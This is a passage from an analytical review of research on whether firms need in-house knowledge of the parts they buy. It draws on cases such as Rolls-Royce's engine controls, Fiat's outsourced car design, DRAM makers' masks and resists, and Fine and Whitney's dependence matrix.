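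The OFT examined whether the venture might harm rival engine makers by refusing to sell them controls. It found that the venture had neither the ability nor the incentive to do this, because Goodrich had strong competitors and already sold mainly to Rolls-Royce. It also thought the two companies might coordinate new product design better.

The venture partly counts against the thesis, because if understanding a bought-in part were enough, Rolls-Royce would not have needed a share in making it. Its main rivals also had ownership ties to control makers. Pratt & Whitney belonged to the same group as the control maker Hamilton Sundstrand. General Electric became a part-owner of FADEC Alliance, whose chief executive said in BAE Systems' *FADEC Alliance to support next-generation GE Aviation engines* that controls would remain "a technological discriminator" for General Electric's engines. He had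 a commercial interest in saying so, but General Electric's decision to own part of the business suggests that it agreed.

Engine makers may simply have wanted a share of the income from spare parts and repairs for control systems, whether or not they valued the knowledge itself. Goodrich earned a gross margin of at most 20 per cent on new controls in 2007, but 50 to 70 per cent on spare parts and repairs, and an engine design can stay in service for 25 to 50 years.

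The venture went ahead as Aero Engine Controls. In 2012 United Technologies, the parent of Pratt & Whitney, took over Goodrich, which would have given a rival half of Rolls-Royce's main control supplier. Rolls-Royce bought Goodrich's half and became the sole owner of the business, which made controls that Rolls-Royce had previously bought.

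## Does a modular design make component knowledge unnecessary?

An advocate of modular design could accept what happened to the aero-engine makers and still think it has little bearing on other products. An engine maker needs people who understand both the engine and its controls because the two affect each other in ways that nobody can fully write down. On this view, a firm that wants to stop paying for such people should design products whose parts connect through standard interfaces.

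### The case for standard interfaces

The best-known version of this argument is Sanchez and Mahoney's *Modularity, flexibility, and knowledge management in product and organization design* (1996). If engineers understand how the parts of a product affect one another, they can specify every interface in full and keep it unchanged for an agreed period. For example, a company that designs disk drives for personal computers needs to know the size of the slot, the shape of the plug, the voltage and the commands the computer will send. It can change anything else without asking anyone. Because the interface specification covers most questions in advance, managers have far less coordinating to do. Sanchez and Mahoney concluded that a firm with a modular product can organise itself in the same way, with teams or companies working independently on separate modules.

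In 1998 Ashish Arora, Alfonso Gambardella and Enzo Rullani extended the argument from products to knowledge. As Brusoni and Prencipe summarise it, engineers can turn what they know into general, abstract pieces, which firms can trade once it is clear who owns them. Some firms will then specialise in making modules and others in combining them. This suggests a different explanation for Granstrand and colleagues' finding that large firms know more than they make. The firms may keep the knowledge in-house only because the law protects it poorly and secrecy is the best way to profit from it. With better property rights, they could leave it to specialists.

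The economist Richard Langlois used the personal computer as an example of such a product. An assembler can buy the processor, memory and disk drive from different companies and put them together while knowing little about how each one works inside. Langlois and Paul Robertson argued in 1992 that this arrangement also helps innovation, because many firms can try different approaches to the same module at once. Baldwin and Clark, in *Managing in an Age of Modularity*, likewise credit modular design with dramatically increasing the computer industry's rate of innovation. If they are right, a computer maker that develops its own components pays twice for the same expertise, and its few engineers have to compete with an entire industry of specialists.

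Electronics has gone a long way in this direction. Brusoni and Pavitt cite Timothy Sturgeon's 2002 study of contract manufacturers, which do the detailed engineering and manufacturing for another company's product design. Sturgeon found that the work tends to divide where one firm can give another its specifications in a highly formal way, and he saw contract manufacturing growing in industries as different as clothing, toys and food processing. But the customer still designs the product, so these arrangements are better evidence that a firm can give up knowledge of manufacturing than that it can give up knowledge of how the parts work.

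The general argument also had less evidence than its influence suggests. Foss (2006), in *Empirical Work on Modularity*, describes Sanchez and Mahoney's paper as largely theoretical, and Langlois and Robertson studied only microcomputers and stereo components. Computers may also have had a second advantage, reusable knowledge, which Ozman (2010), in *The Knowledge Base of Products*, partly credits for the many small, innovative computer firms of the 1980s. A programmer can apply the same skills to the needs of many users. A product with equally clean interfaces but more specialised knowledge might attract fewer suppliers, leaving its buyers with less competition to rely on.

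### Which products can the market coordinate?

Brusoni and Prencipe accept the modularity argument for some products. They sort products by whether engineers can predict how the parts will affect one another and by how fast the parts' technology changes. The four combinations need three types of network, because a loosely coupled network suits two of them.

| Effects of parts on one another | Component technology | Suitable network | Example |
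|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Changes slowly | Decoupled: firms deal with one another through the market | Personal computers |
| Predictable | Changes fast | Loosely coupled, led by a systems integrator | Pharmaceuticals |
| Unpredictable | Changes slowly | Loosely coupled, led by a systems integrator | Cars |
| Unpredictable | Changes fast | Tightly coupled: one firm does most of the work or binds its suppliers closely | Mobile phone systems |

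A decoupled network has no systems integrator. The final producer mixes and matches parts. If it lacks some knowledge, it has time to hire a consultant, buy a licence or buy a part that embodies that knowledge.

In pharmaceuticals, small biotechnology firms each pursue a narrow scientific hypothesis, and a large drug company usually leads the network. The large company needs enough in-house expertise to follow many fast-moving fields. Brusoni and Prencipe expect that once some compounds look promising, the company will drop the weaker lines of research and manage the others more actively, though they concede that the data do not show what happens at that stage.

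Car parts rely on more stable technologies, and suppliers can improve their own parts within the existing design. But a car's noise at high speed depends on the body, chassis, engine and drivetrain together, and engineers do not fully understand how these interact. Only the carmaker can design a new family of cars, and it may have to reorganise its suppliers around the new design. Suppliers accept the carmaker's authority because they believe it knows what it is doing. Brusoni and Prencipe warn that some systems integrators have lost this authority by cutting too many engineers to save money.

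Mobile phone systems, the equipment that runs a phone network, present both difficulties. Brusoni and Prencipe think vertically integrated firms, which can deliver a complete system fitted to a particular customer, have the advantage here.

The model is a sensible way to sort products, but the examples only illustrate it, and Mukai's history of engine controls casts doubt on its account of how networks change. The personal computer also fits the model poorly. Brusoni and Prencipe put it among products with a stable body of knowledge, yet in the same paper their example of uneven technical change is the laptop, which combines a fast-improving processor with a slowly improving battery. Langlois and Robertson even thought that modular networks were especially useful when technology was changing rapidly.

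How fast a part changes internally may matter less than whether the changes affect its interface. A faster processor that fits the same socket and runs the same programs requires almost nothing new from the assembler. If so, the market can coordinate more products than the model suggests, as long as the interfaces stay the same.

### Fujitsu and the modularity trap

Standard interfaces between components do not always last. In *The Modularity Trap*, Chesbrough and Kusunoki (1999) used evidence from hard disk drives to argue that technologies go through phases. At first, the parts of a new technology interact in ways that change quickly and that engineers understand poorly, so a centralised firm handles the technology best. Once engineers learn how the parts interact and turn this knowledge into industry standards, firms can buy the parts from specialists. A new component may then disrupt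 the standards and start the cycle again.

A firm that keeps relying on its suppliers at this point falls into what Chesbrough and Kusunoki call the modularity trap, because nobody in the network knows enough about the whole system to make the new technology work. They also describe an opposite "integrality trap", in which a firm keeps a cumbersome central organisation after standards have made one unnecessary.

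In disk drives, the disturbance came from the recording head, which writes data onto the disk and reads it back. *Hitachi's Overseas Research on Hard Disk Drive* (2006) calls the head the most challenging component in the drive. The new magneto-resistive head read data by sensing small changes in electrical resistance as the magnetised surface passed beneath it. Chesbrough and Kusunoki classify this as an integral technology, meaning that drive makers could not just replace the old head with the new one.

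Fujitsu handled the change better than its competitors. Like them, it had relied heavily on outside suppliers while drives were modular. But according to Chesbrough and Kusunoki, it had kept investing in systems knowledge, materials and component technology in its research laboratories. Brusoni and Prencipe emphasise the systems knowledge, which they argue enabled Fujitsu to anticipate the change. However, Fujitsu's success does not show that a firm can manage with systems knowledge alone, because it had also kept studying materials and components.

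The Fujitsu case is also a single success, explained after the event. Fujitsu was a large electronics company that made computers as well as disk drives, so it could spread the cost of research over several businesses. The same research might have been too expensive for a company that made only drives.

A smaller company might be able to drop the knowledge and rebuild it later if it could reliably predict technological shifts and rehire experts in time. Bouamama and Shibata, in *Quantifying the emergence of modularity trap Case of Hard Disc Drive industry*, say that firms adopting a modular design often need to make such predictions. But *Towards a dynamics of modularity* (2005), which also draws on research in the disk-drive industry, finds that firms out of step with their technology have difficulty adapting, and that their past choices can make the modularity trap worse. This favours paying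 to keep some knowledge before it is needed, although none of these studies estimates how much to spend.

### What Fiat handed over

In the 1990s the Italian carmaker Fiat took the modular approach unusually far. It wanted to spend less on research and development facilities and to use its suppliers' knowledge, especially of electronics. *Beyond product architecture* (Becker and Zirpoli, 2011) describes how Fiat divided the car into systems in the industry's usual way and had suppliers design complete brakes, suspensions, dashboards, air conditioning and safety systems. Fiat kept little beyond the overall architecture, engine development and most of the assembly. At the peak, suppliers did 85 per cent of the engineering design, measured by the value of the vehicle.

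In an earlier paper, *Organising new product development*, Becker and Zirpoli (2003) looked at how Fiat organised this work. In 1996 Fiat created a unit to develop components in advance, so that several models could use them. One manager compared the arrangement to a relay race in which this unit ran first and then handed over to the team responsible for the car, which only had to integrate the components. But the unit passed about 80 per cent of the components on to outside firms. Becker and Zirpoli warned that Fiat was bringing together finished parts without the knowledge behind them. The suppliers would learn from every new design and Fiat would not, so the gap in knowledge between them would widen. Becker and Zirpoli called this "hollowing out".

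This was mainly a prediction from theory, based on data from 1998 to 2001. The 2011 paper is better evidence of what happened because it draws on 77 interviews between 1997 and 2008 with people at Fiat, its research centres and 16 suppliers.

Fiat had handed over the design work just as electronics was making cars less modular. Engineers had designed the fuel and air intake, the engine and the exhaust one after another, and a carmaker could easily leave the catalytic converter to a supplier. Then carmakers added sensors to measure oxygen in the exhaust and software that used the readings to adjust the fuel. Engineers could no longer optimize the converter without also considering the injectors, sensors and software.

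Fiat's project engineers no longer knew enough about the components to write complete specifications for them. Fiat's director of vehicle concept and integration said in 2006 that "you cannot integrate the performance of components you know very little about." Parts built to vague specifications did not perform as Fiat wanted, so Fiat had to get them redesigned and negotiate the cost with the supplier. Launches were late, and the extra time and expense made it hard for the new models to break even.

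Fiat usually fixed the problems before a model went on sale, so they did less harm to the cars than to the projects. Anyone who judged the policy by the finished cars might have thought it was working.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* discusses a European carmaker it calls Alpha, whose history closely resembles Fiat's. The article argues that modular design is good for integrating the physical parts of a car but inadequate for integrating their performance. For example, a supplier can test whether its seat fits standard mountings without knowing anything about the airbag, but how well the seat protects the driver in a crash also depends on the belt, the airbag and the body of the car.

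Fiat's research centres still employed people with a deep knowledge of components, who could in principle have guided the suppliers. But the engineers who dealt with suppliers every day worked on the car projects, which employed about 3,200 people, and these engineers had only a vague idea of how to design the parts. A buyer therefore needs component experts working on the project when someone writes the specification, not just employed elsewhere in the firm.

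It is harder to say how much of Fiat's trouble came from lost knowledge, since Becker and Zirpoli acknowledge that the causes were complex. Fiat did not have significant stakes in its more capable suppliers, or the long history of cooperation with them that might have given it some control over what they knew. Its purchasing department was also pressing suppliers for lower prices while the component unit was trying to involve them early. Fiat might have done less badly with the same engineers but better relations with its suppliers.

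Fiat mistook an integral product for a modular one, so its case proves nothing about products that really are modular. But the mistake was easy to make, because the car became more integral after Fiat had decided what to outsource. MacDuffie (2013) observes that firms often discover unexpected interdependencies only while coordinating outsourced work, and may then take back some of the design or production. A firm that has kept nobody who understands the parts will probably discover these interdependencies later and at greater expense.

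### What Fiat took back

Once Fiat's managers recognised the problem, they wanted to bring the lost skills back in-house, but one of them said they had "no money and no time." They hired some specialists and moved staff between the research centres, the engineering department and Magneti Marelli, a parts maker that Fiat owned. Suppliers' share of the design and engineering of new systems fell from 85 to about 50 per cent.

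Fiat also changed how it chose which parts to design itself. Previously, it had outsourced the same parts on every car, so its engineers never had a chance to design a dashboard. Now it chose one "template" model in each market segment and took responsibility for designing that car's most important systems. It still worked closely with suppliers on these systems, but its own engineers had to make them work in the car. Later "derivative" models reused the solutions, scaled up or down where necessary. For these models, Fiat could give suppliers much more detailed instructions, and could even leave the development of a whole car to an outside engineering company.

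According to Becker and Zirpoli, this cut the development time of some projects from 26 months to 18 or even 15, without additional resources. Fiat was also using computer simulation much more, and over ten years the number of prototypes it needed for a new car fell from 215 to 24. Becker and Zirpoli see the two changes as connected, since engineers can simulate a system more reliably after testing it thoroughly on a template car. But simulation would probably have saved some time under the old policy too, so the template projects probably don't account for the whole reduction.

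### Where a buyer can do without the knowledge

Chemical plants should be among the easiest systems to buy without knowledge of their components, because engineers can put a plant together from a limited set of standard operations, specialists supply the components, and the technology is mature. From the mid-1980s, chemical companies outsourced much of the engineering to specialised firms.

Brusoni and Pavitt agree that the plants are modular and that this division of labour arose largely because the technology was mature. But the chemical companies that managed it well kept their expertise in critical steps such as reactions, catalysts and separation. Companies that gave up that expertise became poor clients, because they could not specify what they needed or help when something went wrong.

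Brusoni and Pavitt also report a comparison of projects by cost growth, engineering and construction time, and how long the plant took to start up. Projects did worst overall when contractors had full responsibility from the beginning and the owner had almost no input. Projects that chemical companies ran alone were not outstanding either, because these companies had lost experienced staff. Joint teams led by whoever had the most relevant expertise got the best results. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the contract from the effect of lacking expertise, since a company may well hand over a whole project because it has already lost its experts. Still, it offers little evidence that a buyer can manage without any expertise.

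*Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization* treats knowledge as a prerequisite for replacing managers with standard interfaces, which suggests that the interfaces alone may not be enough. Someone has to understand how the parts affect one another to write a good standard, and has to keep that understanding current as the parts change. In personal computers, companies such as Intel and Microsoft did much of this work. Intel's extensive knowledge of computers is part of the reason an assembler could know very little about processors.

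The case for dropping component knowledge is therefore strongest where someone reliable maintains the standard, several suppliers compete, and the buyer can test the part by itself. Stereo speakers, many personal computer components, and the commodity parts that Fine and Whitney describe meet these conditions. Whole industries have prospered this way, which is good evidence that assemblers can survive without component knowledge. But to show that they lost nothing by giving it up, we would need to compare them with assemblers that kept it.

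Firms also have to make this decision part by part, since even an integral product such as a car contains some parts that are easy to separate. Fiat even treated the same part differently in different cars, designing the suspension itself for its sports-car template but not for its small, fuel-efficient one. The suspension of a small car presumably affects the rest of the vehicle too, but handling matters less to its buyers, so Fiat took less of a risk by leaving the knowledge to a supplier.

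## What happened when the technology of bought-in parts changed?

The cases of Fiat and Fujitsu cannot show whether knowledge of bought-in parts generally helps firms when technology changes. That requires comparing many firms that went through the same changes with different amounts of knowledge. *What Firms Make vs. What They Know* (Kapoor and Adner, 2012) studies such firms among the makers of DRAM, the memory chips that hold a computer's working data. It covers all 36 firms that sold these chips on the open market, over 12 generations of chip between 1974 and 2005.

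### Masks, resists and memory chips

Each new generation of memory chip holds more data than the last, which is only economical if the circuits get smaller. The main way to shrink them is to improve lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. A machine called an aligner shines ultraviolet light through a mask, which carries the circuit pattern, onto a silicon wafer coated with a chemical called resist. The light changes the resist wherever the mask lets it through, so the manufacturer can remove part of the coating and etch the pattern into the wafer. A 128-megabit chip went through as many as 120 lithography steps.

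The bought-in "parts" in this study are things a chip maker uses in its factory and don't end up in the chip. They have to work together, and nobody can settle all the details in advance. One technical manager told Kapoor and Adner that a mask typically went through three or four redesigns between the laboratory and production. Chip makers also spent many months choosing a resist, and changing it later was very expensive.

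Some chip makers made their own masks and others bought them. None made resist, which takes the skills and scale of a large chemical company, and only Hitachi made aligners. Kapoor and Adner therefore measured a firm's production boundary by whether it made its own masks in the year before it launched a new chip.

Kapoor and Adner measured the knowledge boundary by counting the firm's successful patent applications on masks and on resists in the three years before the launch. Industry experts chose the patent classes, and the researchers checked that specialist mask and resist makers mostly patented in the same ones. They left out knowledge of aligners because a patent on optics or software could just as easily have come from one of the firm's other businesses.

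The outcome was time to market, the number of quarters between the industry's first shipment of a chip generation and a firm's own first shipment. This is a good measure for memory chips, since all the firms sold essentially the same product and prices fell quickly. The market for 64-megabit chips averaged 497 million dollars a quarter in its first two years, so a late firm missed a lot of sales. It also had less time to learn to make the chips cheaply. Still, Kapoor and Adner acknowledge that launching early may not correspond fully with profit.

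They then sorted the 12 generations by the kind of technical change behind them. In eight, the components improved but still worked together in much the same way. The one-megabit chip of 1985, for example, needed only better resist chemistry. In the other four, the change was architectural, meaning that the components also began to affect one another differently. For the 64-kilobit chip of 1979, manufacturers began scanning the light gradually across the wafer instead of exposing it all at once. This required a different aligner and changed how the aligner and the mask worked together.

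### How much time the knowledge saved

Firms that made their own masks were first to market in 10 of the 12 generations. Kapoor and Adner's 2009 working paper estimates how far the average firm that bought its masks lagged behind the average firm that made its own.

| Change in lithography | Lag with average knowledge of masks and resists | Lag with knowledge one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
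| Components only | 2.5 quarters | 1 quarter |
| Architectural | 5 quarters | 2.7 quarters |

Knowledge made up for roughly half of the disadvantage of buying masks, but this took one standard deviation of knowledge among the buyers, or about 12 mask patents and five resist patents in three years. The average buyer had only about six mask patents and two resist patents.

An architectural change hardly affected the firms that made their own masks, but those that bought masks took over 40 per cent longer to reach the market than when only the components changed. The repeated mask redesigns suggest that this was because the mask and the aligner had to change together, and a firm with its own mask makers can presumably try out a new version sooner than one that has to arrange each change with a supplier.

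Kapoor and Adner see a similar pattern in earlier research on other industries. Many aligner makers that bought their lenses left the industry after architectural changes, while Canon, which made its own, stayed. Kapoor and Adner also list Fujitsu among the disk-drive companies that made their own heads and disks during two earlier design changes, so Fujitsu is a less convincing example of a buyer saved by its knowledge.

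In the table, knowledge saves 2.3 quarters when the change is architectural and 1.5 when it isn't, because architectural changes cause longer delays to begin with. The statistical model assumes that a given amount of knowledge shortens a buyer's time to market by the same percentage in both cases, so the table can't show whether knowledge is worth more when the change is architectural. Every launch in the data also followed some change in lithography, so there are no stable periods to compare with. The study supports the claim that knowledge helps when technology changes, but it can't show that it helps more then than at other times.

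Resist is a better test than masks of whether firms benefit from knowledge of components they don't make, because every firm bought its resist. Among firms that also bought their masks, each additional resist patent was associated with a time to market about 4 per cent shorter. Among firms that made their own masks, resist patents made no measurable difference. The published version of *What Firms Make vs. What They Know* likewise reports that the benefits of knowledge went mostly to firms that made none of these components.

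This surprised Kapoor and Adner, who asked people in the industry about it. One expert replied that the firms best at developing technology with suppliers were those that relied on suppliers for most of their technology. If so, a firm needs both knowledge and practice in using it. This fits Fiat's trouble with component experts who worked in its research centres rather than on its car projects. Another possibility is that firms making their own masks had less delay left to cut. But mask patents were associated with earlier launches at these firms, so that is probably not the whole explanation.

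### Did the knowledge cause the earlier launches?

Larger chip makers tended to have more patents on masks and resists and to launch sooner, so stronger firms may simply have done both. When Kapoor and Adner controlled for size, chip makers with more knowledge still launched earlier. They say they found consistent results when they also allowed for lasting differences between firms, such as better management, but they do not print those results.

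These checks make it unlikely that some firms did better only because they were always stronger. Causes that change from one generation to the next are harder to rule out. For example, a chip maker that puts twice as many engineers on its next chip will probably file more patents on masks and resists and also launch sooner. The patents would then predict an early launch even if nobody used the knowledge behind them to deal with a supplier.

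Firms do not choose at random whether to make or buy masks, so Kapoor and Adner first estimated how likely each firm was to buy, based on its size, the number of mask suppliers and other factors. They then used this estimate to correct the comparison of launch times. The number of suppliers is useful here because it affects whether a firm buys its masks but should not affect how quickly it launches relative to its rivals.

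Buying masks was associated with a time to market about 50 per cent longer without the correction and nearly five times as long with it. The lags in the table, which come from separate estimates for the two groups, are far smaller than the corrected figure implies. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. The correction also deals only with the decision to make masks. A firm's decision to invest in knowledge of them may be just as far from random, and there is no similar correction for it.

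Kapoor and Adner's interviews with more than twenty people in the industry provide some evidence of how knowledge could have made the difference. A manager at a firm that bought its components said expertise in masks and resists helped it choose suppliers, but was more valuable for writing contracts and following the suppliers' work during development. Another manager thought buying resist without any expertise would be "a disaster" for a new technology. Managers who have paid for such expertise have some reason to defend it, but their account explains why a buyer with more patents might launch sooner.

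### Emission rules and what carmakers invented

A firm might also build up knowledge of a part only when the technology becomes uncertain. Lee and Veloso (2005), in *Knowledge-partitioning and inter-firm innovation*, looked for this pattern in patents on car emission control from 1970 to 1998, comparing architectural inventions with inventions in the components.

During these years the government imposed technology-forcing regulations, which demand more than existing technology can deliver. Neither carmakers nor their suppliers know at first which design will meet such a limit. Lee and Veloso therefore used the regulations to divide the years into periods of high and low uncertainty.

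Lee and Veloso reported in their 2005 paper that carmakers expanded from architectural knowledge into component invention whenever they faced this uncertainty. Component invention by carmakers also kept growing after the industry had settled on a standard design, which Lee and Veloso had not expected.

Their later article, *Interfirm innovation under uncertainty* (2008), makes a weaker claim. Suppliers led in component invention throughout, and carmakers led in architectural invention. Carmakers were moving towards component invention anyway, and the uncertain periods stand out only when compared with this trend. Suppose, as an invented example, that component inventions would have risen from 40 to 50 per cent of carmakers' patents without any new rules. If the share reached 53 per cent in a period of strict regulation, uncertainty could account for only the last three points.

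Lee and Veloso attribute the trend to the product's life cycle. At first, firms try out different ways of arranging the system, so architectural inventions dominate. Once they settle on one, they work on improving the parts. For carmakers, this life cycle may have mattered more than uncertainty.

Uncertainty had more influence on the suppliers, which moved clearly towards architectural invention in the uncertain periods. Carmakers and suppliers came to know more about each other's work at these times, as the theory predicts. But this overlap can come from suppliers learning more about the whole product, as well as from buyers keeping component experts.

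Using regulation to measure uncertainty has a clear advantage over the chip study. The government set the rules, so a carmaker's own strength cannot explain their timing. But the rules applied to the whole industry, so anything else that changed in the same years could also have affected the patents.

The kind of uncertainty the rules created is also debatable. Wolter and Veloso (2008), in *The Effects of Innovation on Vertical Structure*, treat regulatory uncertainty as a form of demand uncertainty, separate from technological uncertainty. A technology-forcing rule probably creates both, since the carmaker has to guess both whether the government will stick to the limit and how to meet it.

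Firms react to technological uncertainty in different ways. In the research that Wolter and Veloso review, makers of notebook computers responded by bringing the development of new displays in-house, while car firms bought parts when there were plenty of suppliers. A firm that can switch suppliers easily may prefer to let them take the risk of choosing the wrong technology.

Kapoor and Adner connect knowledge with a business result, but all their evidence comes from times of change. Lee and Veloso compare more and less uncertain times, but their patent counts don't show whether the carmakers that invented more components met the rules sooner or at lower cost. So carmakers may have had good reason to do this research, or may have spent money on problems their suppliers would have solved anyway.

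### Software and robots

Digital electronics may explain some of what Lee and Veloso found. A later study, *Digital Innovation and the Division of Innovative Labor*, covers the same emission control systems over the same years. After a major shift in digital controls, suppliers did less component invention relative to carmakers, although many scholars expect suppliers to take on more of the invention in their own components as products become more modular.

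The study attributes this to digital controls, which connect parts of otherwise separate systems. The oxygen sensor, for example, linked the exhaust to the fuel supply. A carmaker that wants the software to work well has a reason to study the sensor and the injectors, even if it buys both.

This research suggests that carmakers' growing interest in components was more than a stage in the product's life cycle, but it is not an independent check on Lee and Veloso because it covers the same industry and period. Some carmakers may have been in the same position as the aero-engine maker that had to learn digital electronics when its suppliers moved away from mechanical controls.

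*Knowledge, firm boundaries, and innovation* (2016) studied another industry, robotics, and found that the leaders in a new generation of "brainy" robots were firms that already had relevant technological knowledge and had users for such robots inside the company. The same firms lagged behind in the old technology, which counts against the idea that they led simply because they were better at everything.

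However, the robotics result does not separate the benefit of the knowledge from the benefit of having in-house users, who could presumably try out new robots and report problems. It also concerns a firm's own innovations, not its dealings with suppliers. If these firms fell behind in the old technology because they had put their effort into the new one, their knowledge had a drawback that a study of the new robots alone would have missed.

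## Which kind of dependence on a supplier is dangerous?

Two chip makers that bought their masks could depend on the mask maker to very different degrees, because one might know a good deal about masks and the other almost nothing. Fine and Whitney distinguish two kinds of dependence, an idea they credit to Geoffrey Parker, then a doctoral student at MIT. A company is dependent for capacity when it could make an item itself but is short of time, money, space or management attention. It is dependent for knowledge when it does not know how to make the item and needs a supplier that does.

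In the French engineering reference *Mastering the concept of subcontracting*, Bloch (2019) makes a similar distinction between capacity subcontracting, when a firm lacks the time or staff to do the work, and specialty subcontracting, when it lacks the equipment or skills. These terms do not exactly match Fine and Whitney's two kinds of dependence. If a company's engineers understand a part well but it has no factory to make it, buying the part is specialty subcontracting by Bloch's definition, while Fine and Whitney would place it somewhere between their two kinds. The aero-engine maker that specified and tested control hardware without ever building any is in this middle position. Fine and Whitney accept that many purchases fall there, and use the two extremes to clarify the issues.

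Toyota in the mid-1990s shows the difference between depending on suppliers for capacity and depending on them for knowledge. It designed and made nearly all of its own engines. It also designed all of its transmissions, but other firms manufactured 70 per cent of them, so it depended on those firms for capacity. It left the design, development and manufacture of its electronics to suppliers and depended on them for knowledge, although it seemed to be starting to build its own electronics skills.

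Toyota's accounts would have shown both the transmissions and the electronics as purchased parts. But Toyota would still have had the designs and some production of its own if a transmission supplier had gone bankrupt, whereas losing an electronics supplier would have forced Toyota to find another company that knew how to do the work.

### Half shafts and a very small disk drive

Fine and Whitney illustrate each kind of dependence with a case. The first is about half shafts, which carry power from the transmission to the wheels of a front-wheel-drive car. Each contains precisely made joints that let the wheel steer and move up and down while it spins. A major American car company made half shafts for itself and sold them to American and Japanese competitors.

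The American customer gave the supplier basic requirements, such as the torque the shaft had to carry and how it connected to the rest of the car. The Japanese customer gave the same information, plus a detailed set of tests the design had to pass. It did not tell the supplier how to design the joints, but its engineers stepped in when a design failed a test. One of the supplier's design engineers said, "They will lead us to find the answer they already know is right." He explained that they knew the answer because their company made similar shafts itself.

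Fine and Whitney conclude that the Japanese customer depended on the supplier only for capacity, while the American customer depended on it for knowledge. If a shaft failed, the American customer would presumably have had to wait for the supplier to find out why. The case illustrates the difference well, but it rests on one engineer's account, and Fine and Whitney do not report whether the Japanese customer got better shafts or paid less for them. The Japanese customer also still made shafts, so the case is not evidence that a buyer could give the same help after it stopped making them.

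The second case is the Kittyhawk, a disk drive that Hewlett-Packard launched in 1992. It was smaller than a matchbox, according to StorageNewsletter's *Kittyhawk HDD From HP in 1.3-Inch Form Factor*. Hewlett-Packard had decided a few years earlier that it could not afford to keep up with every technology in a disk drive. It set the requirements for size, storage capacity and power consumption, and designed the software and the system that controlled reading and writing. Other companies designed the motor, disks, heads, arms and chips, and Citizen Watch in Japan assembled the drive.

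Fine and Whitney asked people inside and outside Hewlett-Packard what would stop Citizen from hiring the same suppliers and selling disk drives itself. Insiders usually answered that Hewlett-Packard could predict what performance and price the market would demand in two years and turn this into engineering specifications. The company felt safe because it depended on others only for knowledge of components and kept the knowledge of the whole system.

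The Kittyhawk failed anyway, but apparently not because of its suppliers. Tech Monitor reported that Hewlett-Packard discontinued the drive because its target markets, such as parts of mobile computing, had not grown as expected. The Kittyhawk had 28 per cent of the open market for drives under two inches in 1993, but that market was too small to justify further investment. In July 1996 the company announced that it would stop making disk-drive mechanisms altogether, at a cost of about 150 million dollars, according to a stock-market filing (Hewlett-Packard, 1996).

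If anything, the case shows a weakness in the insiders' answer, not that suppliers will push out a buyer that depends on them for knowledge. Hewlett-Packard failed to foresee what the market would want, which was one of the two skills that were supposed to protect it, and knowing more about motors and heads would not have helped.

### The skills a buyer needs

A buyer's competence can fall anywhere between knowing nothing about a part and being able to make it. Fine and Whitney list nine skills, each of which generally requires more in-house knowledge than the one before.

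| Skill | Part of the minimum? |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify qualified bidders | Yes |
| 2. Write a competent specification | Yes |
| 3. Evaluate bids | Implied |
| 4. Verify that the item meets the specification | Yes |
| 5. Improve a bid | No |
| 6. Help the supplier technically | No |
| 7. Help the supplier operationally | No |
| 8. Improve the item after receiving it | No |
| 9. Make the item in-house | No |

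A firm that buys half shafts and has the first four skills can choose a supplier, tell it what the shafts must do and reject bad shafts. A firm that also has the fifth might point out that a cheaper steel would do. If it has the sixth and seventh as well, it could help the supplier correct a faulty joint or fix a problem on the production line.

Fine and Whitney say a buyer must at least be able to write a competent specification, find or develop a competent supplier, and make sure that the supplier has met the specification. They don't list evaluating bids separately, but a buyer can hardly find a competent supplier without doing it. A buyer that has to develop a supplier through training will probably need the sixth and seventh skills as well. Fine and Whitney cite research by Takahiro Fujimoto in which Toyota took 20 years to develop some suppliers enough that it could buy most of a given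 item from them as a black-box part.

They then say the crucial question is what other in-house capabilities a firm needs to support these minimal skills. Their answer is systems engineering, which means splitting up a product and specifying its parts. This makes sense for the product as a whole, since someone has to do this work whether the firm makes the parts or buys them. But it leaves open how much a systems engineer has to know about each part.

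The half-shaft case suggests the answer may be a lot. The Japanese customer's detailed tests were examples of the second and fourth skills, but the customer probably wrote them well because it had the ninth. Whitney (2004) adds in a later set of lecture slides, *Is The Make/Buy Decision a Core Competence?*, that a Toyota specification for a drive shaft included a limit on vibration. Many other parts also affect how much a car shakes, including the engine, its mounts, the suspension and the tyres. To set a reasonable limit for the shaft, an engineer has to know how much of the shaking the shaft causes and how much a supplier can reduce that.

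A buyer without such knowledge can still write a specification, but perhaps not a competent one. Fine and Whitney mention a machine-tool customer that demanded impossible accuracy because it believed this would get it the best quality, even if the supplier fell short. They suggest the customer had a lot of money, few engineering skills, or both. A specification like this also makes the fourth skill useless, because the buyer already knows the machine will fail when measured and still can't tell whether it is good enough.

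Firms may not realise which employees have the necessary skills until those employees have gone. Whitney's slides include a story about how Hewlett-Packard discovered what the managers it had laid off had been doing. The slides also cite *From buyer to integrator* (Parker and Anderson, 2002), a study of a large personal-computer maker that had outsourced most of its design and manufacturing. The company created a new job for highly skilled generalists, whom it called supply-chain integrators. They coordinated product development, marketing, production and logistics across several firms, from the first concept to delivery.

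These integrators are some evidence that a firm needs only broad knowledge if its product is as modular as a computer. But a firm cannot easily train such people. *Managing Outsourced Product Design* (Anderson, Davis-Blake and Parker, 2007) found preliminary evidence that the people who manage the connection between a buyer and its suppliers had little formal training in key skills and learned on the job. If that is typical, a firm that loses its experienced people also loses its main way of training new ones.

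Fine and Whitney also ask how much knowledge it is economical to keep, and whether a company that has "got off the bus" can ever get back on. They answer neither question.

### One purchase in four situations

Fine and Whitney argue that the risk of buying a part depends on both the kind of dependence and how easily the part can be separated from the rest of the product. They combine the two in a matrix.

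| | Dependent for capacity | Dependent for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Separable item** | Best opportunity for outsourcing | Potential trap |
| **Integral item** | Can live with outsourcing | Worst situation |

The same purchase can fall into any of the four cells. Suppose a carmaker buys half shafts for a basic delivery van. The shaft only has to carry the torque and fit at both ends, so it is easy to separate from the rest of the van. If the carmaker also makes shafts but its factory is full, it can send its drawings to several suppliers and take the best offer. If the offers are poor, it can add a shift at its own factory. Its managers can spend their time on parts that matter more to customers.

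If the carmaker has never made a shaft, it can still buy a standard one that works well, but it will have more trouble telling whether the price is fair. Fine and Whitney call this a potential trap because suppliers that know as much as the buyer, or more, could assemble the same parts and replace it. The danger is small here because a half-shaft maker is far from able to build a van. It is greater for a firm that buys nearly all of its product this way, as Hewlett-Packard did with the Kittyhawk.

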